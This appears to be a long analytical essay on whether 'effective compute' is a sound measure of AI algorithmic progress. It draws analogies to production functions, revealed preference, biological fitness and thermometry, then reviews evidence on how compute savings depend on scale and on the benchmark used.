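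Warren Hogan had already noticed the problem in 1958. The points for 1943 to 1949 lay well off Solow's curve, and Solow had left them out of the regressions. The method reliably fits correct data, and Hogan traced the gap to an arithmetical error.

*The Aggregate Production Function* (Felipe and McCombie, 2025) reviews Solow's replies. Solow conceded to Hogan that the method was tautological, "but not all tautology is bad". Each year's residual is true by definition, but profit shares in the American data ranged from 0.31 to 0.40, and if they had varied much more, a single curve would have fitted badly. In 1974 Solow refitted the HUMBUG data, this time assuming a steady rate of technical change. R² fell to 0.005, and the exponent on capital was negative. Solow wrote that if real data behaved like that, nobody would be having the argument.

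Felipe and McCombie then ran the same regression on the American data from Solow's 1957 paper, which Solow had not reported doing. The overall fit was good, but this came from the time trend. The exponent on capital was −0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and far from 0.35. Shaikh replied that no economic theory requires technical change to be steady, and that a flexible enough curve for B restores the fit. The curve Shaikh produced had 16 parameters for 38 data points.

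Both sides of that exchange were partly right. The production function can be tested against data if the rate of technical change is assumed to be steady, and the data contradicted it. If the rate can vary freely, the function can't fail, and it fits HUMBUG as well as it fits the United States. The same choice arises with effective compute, where A can follow a shared trend or take a separate value for every model.

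In his last reply, in 1987, Solow objected that Shaikh's argument would apply "word for word" to a single factory with one physical product and a full list of physical inputs, where a production function surely does exist. Felipe and McCombie answer that an economist with physical data would leave prices out of the regression, so the accounting equation would play no part in it. To show the difference, they simulated ten firms with true physical exponents of 0.25 on labor and 0.75 on capital, which set prices by adding a third to their wage costs. A regression on the money values fitted almost perfectly, but it returned 0.75 for labor and 0.25 for capital because those were the income shares the pricing rule produced. When they replaced the physical quantities with random numbers, the regression on money values still fitted.

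Effective compute is better off here than the production function, because no accounting rule ties a model's benchmark scores to its training compute. The scores come from a test and the compute from counting operations, so an analyst who plots one against the other could have found no relationship.

The scope of Shaikh's argument is still disputed. Temple (2010), in *Aggregate production functions, growth economics, and the part-time tyranny of the identity*, accepts that the problem is real and should be better known, but thinks Felipe and McCombie have sometimes exaggerated its scope. Sabatino (2026), in *Humbug Labor Values*, argues that Shaikh later made the same mistake in his own evidence for the labor theory of value. That evidence is a high correlation between the labor that goes into each industry's output and its sales, which Sabatino says is also produced by rearranging national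 accounts.

### Preference and choice

Economists explain people's choices by their preferences, but they infer those preferences from the choices. In work that began in 1938, Samuelson made this circular reasoning useful by asking which patterns of choice no preferences could explain.

Suppose that apples cost $1 and loaves $2 one week, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves. In each week, the shopper could have bought the other week's basket for $8. The first week's choice therefore implies a preference for the first basket, but the second week's choice implies the reverse. No stable preference fits both choices, provided that the shopper would rather have more food than less.

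Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a shopper's record contains no contradictions of this kind, including longer loops through three or more baskets, some well-behaved set of preferences explains all of it. Afriat also proposed a score for how bad a contradiction is, based on how far one must shrink the shopper's budgets to remove it. In the example the score is 0.8, where 1 means full consistency.

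Hal Varian turned this into a practical test in 1982, and postwar American consumption data passed. The test was easy to pass because spending grew nearly every year. Consumers could usually afford the previous year's basket but rarely the next year's, and a contradiction requires both. AI has a similar problem because newer models usually have both more training compute and higher scores, so the data rarely contradict an explanation based on effective compute.

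Effective compute could produce a contradiction like the shopper's. Recipe Y might reach a score of 60 with a fifth of the compute recipe X needs, while X reaches 90 with half the compute Y needs. Y is then more efficient at 60 and X at 90, so no single multiplier can describe the pair.

Psychologists found contradictions in people's preferences by measuring them in two ways. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a likely small win and one with an unlikely large win, and also to price each bet. Many people chose the likely win but put a higher price on the other bet, a conflict that their choices alone would not have revealed.

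### Fitness and survival

The slogan "survival of the fittest" is open to the same charge of circularity, because it is true by definition if "the fittest" means the organisms that survive and reproduce.

Susan Mills and John Beatty's 1979 paper *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* answered the charge that explaining reproductive success by fitness is circular. They proposed that fitness is a propensity, the number of offspring an organism can be *expected* to leave given its traits and environment. Salt is soluble in the same sense even if nobody ever puts it in water. Mills and Beatty gave the example of identical twins, one of whom is killed by lightning while the other goes on to have children. If fitness meant actual offspring, the surviving twin would be fitter, which is absurd because the two have the same bodies and live in the same place. If fitness is a propensity, fitter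 organisms usually leave more offspring, but bad luck can reverse the result, especially in a small population.

The problem is then to measure the propensity, which biologists can sometimes do without counting descendants. Dark peppered moths became rarer in Britain as the air grew cleaner. Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years in an unpolluted part of Cambridge and recorded which ones disappeared. Birds ate a larger share of the dark ones, and the difference was large enough to explain the decline in the wild.

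A single expected number of offspring doesn't always capture fitness, as Beatty and Susan Finsen acknowledged in 1989. A type that doubles every year grows fourfold in two years. A type that triples in good years and only replaces itself in bad ones also averages two offspring, but it grows only threefold over one good year and one bad one. Biologists kept the concept of fitness but gave up the idea that one average always captures it.

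The propensity reading suits the efficiency multiplier A well. A would describe what a recipe tends to do across many training runs, and one model's score would be evidence about A but wouldn't define it. The fivefold gap in training compute between Grok 4 and GPT-5 could then be partly luck, and we would need more runs to tell how much of it came from the recipe.

### Thermometers without a theory of heat

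Early thermometer makers assumed that a liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter. They could check this only by comparing the expansion with the temperature, which they needed a thermometer to measure. Hasok Chang describes this problem in the 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*.

Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings, even though makers marked each one at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between into 100 equal parts. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read about 44 and a water thermometer about 26, so at most one of them could be right.

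In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer fluid by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. The mixture should end up halfway between the two temperatures, and mercury came closest to reading 50. But the test assumes that water absorbs the same amount of heat for each degree, and nobody could check that without an accurate thermometer.

In the 1840s Victor Regnault tested thermometers in a way that needed almost no theory. An object has one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type must agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, so Regnault rejected mercury as the standard. Air thermometers agreed even when they contained air at different densities, though this didn't prove that they were right. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then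 defined temperature from the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance, and his experiments with James Joule showed that air thermometers had been very nearly correct.

AI researchers have no theory of capability comparable to Thomson's theory of heat, but Regnault's method suggests that they could make progress without one. If several teams measure the same recipe's multiplier with different tests and training sizes and get very different answers, at least some of their procedures are unsuitable, even if nobody yet knows which one is right.

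### The marks of a legitimate inferred quantity

The inferred quantities that held up best could also be measured a second way, as with the moths and the air thermometers. Researchers can measure A a second way by retraining old and new recipes side by side, as Hernandez and Brown did. This measurement is independent only if the researcher doesn't use the released models' scores to choose the slope or the reference algorithm.

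The data must also have been able to contradict the inferred quantity. Regnault's mercury thermometers failed their test, but the HUMBUG regression could not have failed because its rate of technical change was free to vary. Assuming a steady rate made it possible for Solow's function to fail. Effective compute can fail in the same way if we assume that A grows at a steady rate, or that one multiplier holds for every test.

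Success on new cases is the hardest of the three to get. In Solow's field, Abramovitz found that American productivity had grown at a nearly constant rate since the 1880s, and asked whether it would continue. Around 1970 productivity growth slowed sharply, and economists never agreed on why. The residual had risen steadily for some eighty years, but nobody knew what it consisted of, so nobody could say what would keep it rising. Forecasters who extend the growth of A to 2030 have only about fifteen years of measurements.

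## Does an algorithm's compute saving stay the same at every scale?

Many algorithmic improvements save about the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers saves far more in large runs, and so do some newer designs. When the saving grows with scale, a compute multiplier is only accurate at the scale where it was measured. Some of the yearly gains that seem to come from new algorithms therefore come from using the same few algorithms in larger runs. The best evidence comes from tiny models, so the size of this effect in today's leading systems is less certain than its existence.

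### Savings in small models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied a statistical model to hundreds of published systems and estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that figure by testing the improvements directly with ablations, which replace one part of a modern system with an older one to see how much worse it gets. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant reached.

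Most of the changes saved little compute. A newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) reduced compute by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The learning rate schedule made less than a 5% difference. The largest savings came from AdamW, an optimizer that was 1.67 times as efficient as the older SGD, and from a better method of keeping the numbers inside the network in a steady range, which reduced compute by a factor of 1.87.

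The savings also overlapped. The shortfall mentioned earlier, from a predicted 21.7× to a measured 7.9×, includes the switch from LSTMs, but the overlap was about as large without it. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older parts back at once to make a "Retro Transformer", the modern recipe was only 1.33× as efficient as the retro one, against a predicted 3.55×. They compare swapping one part at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, so the swap exaggerates how much each part contributed.

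This leaves most of the 22,000× unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other papers for three improvements they did not test: better data (3×), better ways of splitting text into units (1.6×) and mixture of experts (2×), a design in which a network contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each word. These bring the total for small models to about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

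### A gap that widens with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each family. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the rest:

modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / T^0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / T^0.067

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two losses equal, with the LSTM using A times as much compute, gives a multiplier that grows with scale:

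A is proportional to T^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about T^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's saving by about 2.4. At the ablations' loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the floor, the saving is 7.9×. At 2.5 above the floor, it is 29×. At the compute of notable models in 2017, the year of the first transformer, it is about 77× according to the fitted curves.

The modern and Retro transformers had nearly the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089), and the choice between AdamW and SGD also made little difference to it. These improvements roughly fit the simple picture of effective compute, in which an improvement saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the combined result that none of the changes has much effect on the exponent, but they did not scale up each change separately.

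Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, which was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text rather than in the kind of network they use. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 implies that both should grow by roughly a factor of three. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute saved by switching to the newer advice, which gives about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4× at 10^22 and 7× at 10^23. The calculation assumes that developers followed the first recommendation and then the second, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

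At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' figure for 2023, the extrapolated savings are 352× for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7× for the better balance of parameters and text, and 2.6× for everything else, including mixture of experts. Together they multiply to about 3,360×, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total is only about 20×. The 2023 total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, which Gundlach and colleagues think could come from data, many small innovations or an error in the exponents.

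Gundlach and colleagues have revised this work, so other accounts of it give different totals. The abstract they submitted to ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives 6,930× for the same period. Forethought quotes 21,400× for 2017 to 2025, also from an earlier version.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, and the extrapolation extends four or five orders of magnitude beyond them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that scale-dependence might vary with scale. Two lines that are straight at 10^17 FLOP might therefore bend before 10^22.

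The result is also very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the 22,000× they were trying to explain, but it is so wide that the rough agreement is weak support. In every case, most of the total still came from the two scale-dependent changes.

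The fitted exponents have margins of error of at most 0.001, so statistical noise is a smaller worry than the possibility that someone could train LSTMs better. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that SGD looked inherently worse than newer optimizers for transformers until other researchers found settings that almost closed the gap. If the same happened for LSTMs, the transformer's advantage would grow by less than 2.4× for each tenfold increase in scale.

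*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check from larger runs, using the translation results in the original transformer paper. One transformer needed 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match or beat a rival that used 7.7 × 10^19, a saving of roughly 23×. A bigger one needed 2.3 × 10^19 to perform about as well as a system that used 1.2 × 10^21, a saving of roughly 52×. The saving was larger in the bigger comparison, but both are below the 77× estimated from the small language models for 2017. The comparison is loose because translation scores are not the same measure as loss and the rivals came from different teams.

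Earlier studies also disagree about whether a network's design can change the exponent. According to the review by Gundlach and colleagues, one study of speech models found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, while studies of other designs and optimizers found little difference. No other group appears to have repeated Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM comparison for language models at a larger scale.

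They also didn't run experiments on data or on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Epoch AI thinks better data is the other main reason measured progress has been so fast. It points out that capabilities improved during the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains come from running old algorithms at a larger scale.

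### Savings that grow, and savings that shrink

Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent improvements, which help about equally at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which do little for small models or even harm them but help large models a lot. They trained small models with GPT-2's design at two sizes and measured how many times faster a model with each change reached the baseline's loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two at the best loss it reached. Two of the changes were more efficient versions of attention, the step in which a transformer relates each word to the others.

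| Change | Saving with about 50 million parameters | Saving with about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two plus FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The first two rows fit the label "compute-dependent", since the penalty for using them almost disappeared in the larger model. The last three don't fit Sanderson and colleagues' label, "compute-independent", as well. Roughly doubling the number of parameters cut the combined saving nearly in half, so by this measure none of these changes has a constant multiplier.

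These results are weak evidence because each run lasted 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish learning. Two entries also look inconsistent. In the larger model, both kinds of attention that use less compute reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a multiplier of at least 1. However, the savings from the three combined changes came close to multiplying. Multiplying their separate figures gives 3.65× in the smaller model and 1.92× in the larger one, close to the measured 3.48× and 1.80×. The large overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found may therefore depend on which changes researchers combine.

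The evidence on mixture of experts is much stronger, and it contradicts the constant 2× in the total above. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They found that the saving over a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every word, rises with compute as a power law. For one design they predicted a saving of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP. They then built a model with that design, which had 17.5 billion parameters and used 0.85 billion of them at a time. It reached a lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the researchers committed to a number before the test, the result could have shown that their multiplier was wrong. However, both models trained on the same text, so the test didn't compare each design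 at its own best balance of size and text.

Whether a saving seems to grow or shrink with scale can depend on what else changes as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) found that the advantage of mixture of experts grew with scale when both the amount of training text and the size of each expert could vary. Earlier studies, which held one or the other fixed, had found that the advantage faded or even reversed. The paper estimated a saving of 20× at 10^20 FLOP and over 40× beyond 10^25, though the second figure is for runs more than a thousand times larger than its own. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) also reports a growing advantage between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

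The estimates still vary widely. A reader commenting on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* calculated a saving of 3× for a model that uses an eighth of its experts at a time and 6× for one that uses a thirty-second. The reader argued that studies that add a dense model as an afterthought tend to train either it or the mixture-of-experts model on the wrong amount of text, and so underestimate the difference. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes when adding experts mainly changes the constant in a scaling law and not the exponent. In those cases, the saving would stay the same at every scale.

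Some savings may disappear in large runs. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped when compute was small but became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Forethought expects the saving there to grow with scale, because a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, but acknowledges that nobody has measured this cleanly.

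### Progress relative to what?

The same models can show 63% yearly progress relative to LSTMs and none relative to dense transformers because some algorithms save more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts, all built to the same recipe, with training compute growing about 4.1× a year. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, so the models' multiplier relative to LSTMs rises even though no algorithm changes, while their multiplier relative to dense transformers stays at 2×.

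The lack of growth depends on mixture of experts reducing compute by the same factor at every scale. Krajewski and colleagues estimate that the saving instead rises from 20× at 10^20 FLOP to 40× at 10^25, in which case it would grow about 9% a year.

| Reference algorithm | Yearly growth of A for the same series of models |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 63% |
| Dense transformer, if mixture of experts always saves 2× | 0% |
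| Dense transformer, if the saving grows from 20× to 40× | about 9% |

All three figures can be correct. A developer can't learn from the first row how much better next year's recipe will be than this year's, because the recipe in that row is fixed by construction. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even if exponential progress relative to some old algorithm were certain to continue, it would not guarantee any progress relative to current models.

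A forum comment titled *Fwiw it's unclear to me whether epoch's methodology would make this mistake* objects that researchers can avoid the problem by comparing models with equal compute but different release dates. If the later model is no better, they will find no progress. This is right for comparisons at equal compute, but newer models usually have more compute, so researchers often have to use an assumed curve to estimate how the models would compare at equal compute. They can then mistake scale-dependence for progress.

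### If compute stops growing

The model C = min(A, T) × T, from Cunningham and colleagues, is an extreme case of scale-dependence. A is the quality of the best known algorithms, whether or not there is enough compute to exploit it, and T is compute. When A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise C until T catches up with A.

| T | A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
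| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, and raising it to 1,000 has no further effect. Doubling T then quadruples capability, because the larger run also uses more of the algorithms that already existed. A researcher who measured the compute saving in the third row would get 100, not 1,000. Effective compute would still describe that model correctly, but it would not show that some algorithms were unused or what happens when T doubles.

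This matters most for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development by improving algorithms. The main calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is one example, and it treats a doubling of A as equal to a doubling of T. If the extreme model were right, the effect of algorithms would eventually drop to zero, and AI researchers working with a fixed amount of compute would stop making AI more capable.

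Actual algorithms don't behave this badly. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, transformers had a 7.9× compute advantage over LSTMs even in tiny runs, so the advantage shrinks at small scale but doesn't vanish. The recent gains in capability without much more training compute are also evidence against a hard ceiling.

### Would researchers find different algorithms?

Cunningham and colleagues themselves raise an objection to this reading of the past. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were scaling up. Developers couldn't use or even test a design that needs a thousand times more compute than anybody has. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of runs of a fixed size, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. If it happened in AI, progress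 under fixed compute could be much faster than the history of scaling suggests.

The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss, a fixed target, has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which suggests that small-scale progress can be fast when people aim for it. The four newer parts in the modern transformer of Gundlach and colleagues together saved only 1.33× in compute. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-2 record includes three years after the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and it measures training time, which also falls when chips carry out the same operations faster. For example, FlashAttention cut one of the training runs by Sanderson and colleagues from 484 minutes to 320 at almost the same FLOP efficiency.

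Epoch AI doubts that large savings at fixed compute are easy to find, because somebody would probably have found them already. It doesn't rule out that a large number of very capable AI researchers could find them. Forethought adds that large runs make scale-dependent algorithms easier to notice. In a large 2026 run, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, but in a small run the difference might be hard to distinguish from the effects of careful tuning. Fixing compute would therefore remove some of the evidence that leads researchers to better designs.

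*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports Davidson's reply that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments are now close to the size of the largest runs. Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. Both could be right if experiments need to reach a certain size, but one smaller than the final run.

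The total includes only two big scale-dependent changes, too few to tell us much about how often such changes occur. One reader of the linkpost thought that progress without more compute would be slow because almost everything else had contributed so little. Another thought the same result meant that nobody could predict the effect of a third change, if two had produced most of the progress.

### What happens to E as a single number

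When an algorithm's compute saving changes with scale, effective compute is still well defined for a given model, measure of capability and reference algorithm. But it no longer splits into two independent factors, physical compute and the algorithmic multiplier A. If the reference is an LSTM and the fitted curves hold, doubling a transformer's compute multiplies its effective compute by about 2.6 rather than 2, because A rises as well.

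That is harmless in a forecast as long as compute keeps growing at its usual pace. Suppose T grows 4× a year and researchers measure A growing 3× a year, so E grows 12× a year and a 1,000-fold increase takes 2.8 years, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that scaling alone accounts for a factor of 1.63 in A's yearly growth, as in the LSTM comparison. New algorithms then contribute only about 1.84× a year. If compute stops growing, E takes 6.3 years to rise 1,000-fold in the simple forecast and 11.3 years in the corrected one. Data from a period of steady scaling fit both forecasts equally well. With a recent transformer as the reference, the correction might be small or zero, so a published growth rate for A needs to be accompanied by both its reference algorithm and the range of compute over which it was measured.

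Whether savings depend on scale also matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. If savings are the same at every scale, developers can keep making progress under a limit by improving their algorithms, which is why some proposals would also restrict algorithmic research. Forethought argues that if most savings depend on scale, a compute limit would by itself hold back much of the algorithmic progress, which weakens the case for restricting research.

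Even researchers who stress scale-dependence sometimes leave it out of their models. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), including Gundlach, ask in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* whether developers with small fixed budgets will catch up with those who spend more each year. Their model multiplies both groups' compute by the same yearly factor for algorithmic progress. If larger runs gain more from new algorithms, developers with small budgets would benefit less from each year's progress, and they would catch up more slowly in the cases where the model predicts that they catch up.

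A compute multiplier can vary with scale without making the explanation circular. Gundlach and colleagues' curve implies a specific saving for the next larger pair of models, which a test could contradict. The explanation becomes circular only if researchers redraw the curve to fit each new model.

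## Do different measures of capability give the same compute saving?

The same improvement can cut the compute needed by a factor of thousands on one test and not at all on another, so a multiplier means little unless the test is named. Defenders of effective compute have a strong point that stretching or squeezing a test's scale doesn't matter, because researchers only need to know which of two models is better to match them. Problems arise when researchers switch tests, average over them, or multiply gains from different ones.

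### What a change of scale leaves alone

Suppose a researcher replaces the capability score C with g(C), where g is any function that always rises, such as the logarithm. The reference algorithm's curve F becomes g(F), and the multiplier is now the A that solves

g(F(A × T)) = g(C)

Since g never gives the same value for two different scores, this equation holds exactly when F(A × T) = C, which is the original equation, so A is the same. Two models that tie on a test still tie after we convert their scores to another scale, just as two pans of water at the same temperature in Celsius are also at the same temperature in Fahrenheit. We can therefore calculate A without deciding whether going from 40 to 50 is as big an improvement as going from 80 to 90.

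The shape of F does depend on the scale. Suppose the reference algorithm has a time horizon of 1 hour with 10^25 FLOP and 4 hours with 10^26, and a forecaster wants to know how much compute it would need to reach 40 hours. It would need about 46 times the compute of the larger run if each tenfold increase multiplies the horizon by four, but a trillion times if each tenfold increase adds three hours. Both curves fit both results, and on either one a recipe that reaches 1 hour with 10^24 FLOP has a multiplier of 10, because the reference algorithm needs 10^25 FLOP to do the same.

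Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the same distinction. Effective compute gives meaningful ratios of efficiency, but a model with ten times the effective compute of another isn't thereby ten times as capable. Lewis adds that forecasters who set a threshold in FLOP have postponed the question of what the scale means, since their forecast then depends on whether that many FLOP brings the ability they care about.

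The points above concern one measure under different labels, but two different tests can rank the same models in different orders.

### One improvement, many multipliers

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is the widest collection of examples, though it is now dated. It covers techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They searched published results for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the technique's multiplier. Most techniques had a multiplier above 5 on some test, and many were above 20. Applying them usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. The gains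 varied greatly by task.

| Technique | Largest saving | Smallest saving |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (a model that can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools) | over 20×, on factual, mathematical and date questions | none, on translation |
| Looking up similar text in a database | about 43×, on one collection of text | almost none, on two others |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | over 26×, on a set of language tasks | about 2×, on two other tests |
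| InstructGPT (training on human demonstrations and ratings) | over 3,900×, on following instructions | none, on many language tests |

Toolformer's training took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and on mathematics it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23. Its effective compute was therefore at least 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for mathematics and 1.5 × 10^22 for translation, even though it had a translation tool. These two values differ by a factor of about 20.

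Every language model has a pretraining loss, but that loss depends on the text used to measure it, so the compute saving can too. The second row of the table is mostly about loss, and covers a technique that lets a model consult stored text as it predicts the next word. On a third collection of web text, the technique's saving was 8× to 17×.

Part of the spread comes from F rather than the techniques. As in the earlier example with three assumed curves, the same gain in score gives a larger multiplier where extra compute adds fewer points. Davidson and colleagues point out that a high multiplier can mean that the technique is very good or that extra compute does very little on that test.

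Their work also shows the limits of the argument about order as a defence of A. Google made Minerva by training a language model further on carefully cleaned science and mathematics papers. The version with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary model with 540 billion on MATH, a set of competition problems, so the multiplier was more than 67 however the scores are scaled. To get an exact figure, Davidson and colleagues had to assume that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. They got 1,700, or 1.2 million if the model also submitted the most common answer from many attempts. They found some of these figures implausibly high and suspected that the straight-line assumption was the cause. On two easier tests, the extra training gave a compute saving of only about 5×.

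Some techniques have no multiplier. Programs that let a model plan, remember and act can enable it to do things that the bare model can't, such as run a chemistry experiment with laboratory equipment. Davidson and colleagues declined to express those gains in compute.

Each of these estimates is weak. Some of the models weren't trained with the best balance of model size and training text, the inventors of a technique may have chosen tests that favored it, and human ratings of InstructGPT measured almost exactly what its developers had trained it for. Still, the gap between 3,900 and 1 is too large for noise to explain.

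### Reasoning models

One could reply that tools and prompts are narrow tricks, and that a deeper change in training would help on every measure. Reasoning models are a good test of this, because developers use reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length before answering.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute to OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this gave about 9×. Across GPQA, the hardest MATH problems and a mock version of an American mathematics contest, their estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic models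 ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×.

The gains differed even between mathematics tests. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock contest than on MATH, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH. With its largest allowance for thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a multiplier four times as high on the mock contest as on GPQA. Reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI could check, and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others.

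The gain was fairly general, certainly more so than a calculator's, but not uniform. Ho and Berg suggest that models improve most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because that makes reinforcement learning easier. Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, so the average gain on benchmarks probably overstates the average gain across all work.

A reasoning model also uses more compute when it answers. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as much text. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer answers. T doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer, so the same trained model has a larger A when it thinks for longer. A published multiplier therefore needs to come with the amount of thinking allowed as well as the name of the test.

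### One index from many tests

The natural remedy is to average. The ECI does this with a method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* page describes, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which have the same difficulty but different slopes.

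| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The program uses no information about training compute or release dates, so the ECI could have turned out to be unrelated to compute. This counts in favor of the ECI as a measure of C.

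Epoch AI argues for a single number because benchmarks mostly agree about which models are better. Its *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical order. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as for those in the same subject (0.79). Epoch AI warns that these correlations are high partly because the models range so widely in capability. GPT-2 ranks below Claude Opus 4.5 on nearly any test, so benchmarks that include both will agree even if they would order this year's models quite differently. Forecasters who compare recent models will therefore find less agreement than 0.73 suggests.

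Developers may also train for the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked for this by fitting the index separately to benchmarks that leading companies report and to benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, on the paper's original scale, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. That is under three months of progress at the usual pace. But given the paper's slope of capability against compute, an error of 0.12 units in the index would change A by a factor of about 2.

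The index also doesn't show differences between companies' models. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Two models with the same ECI can therefore have different multipliers on almost every test.

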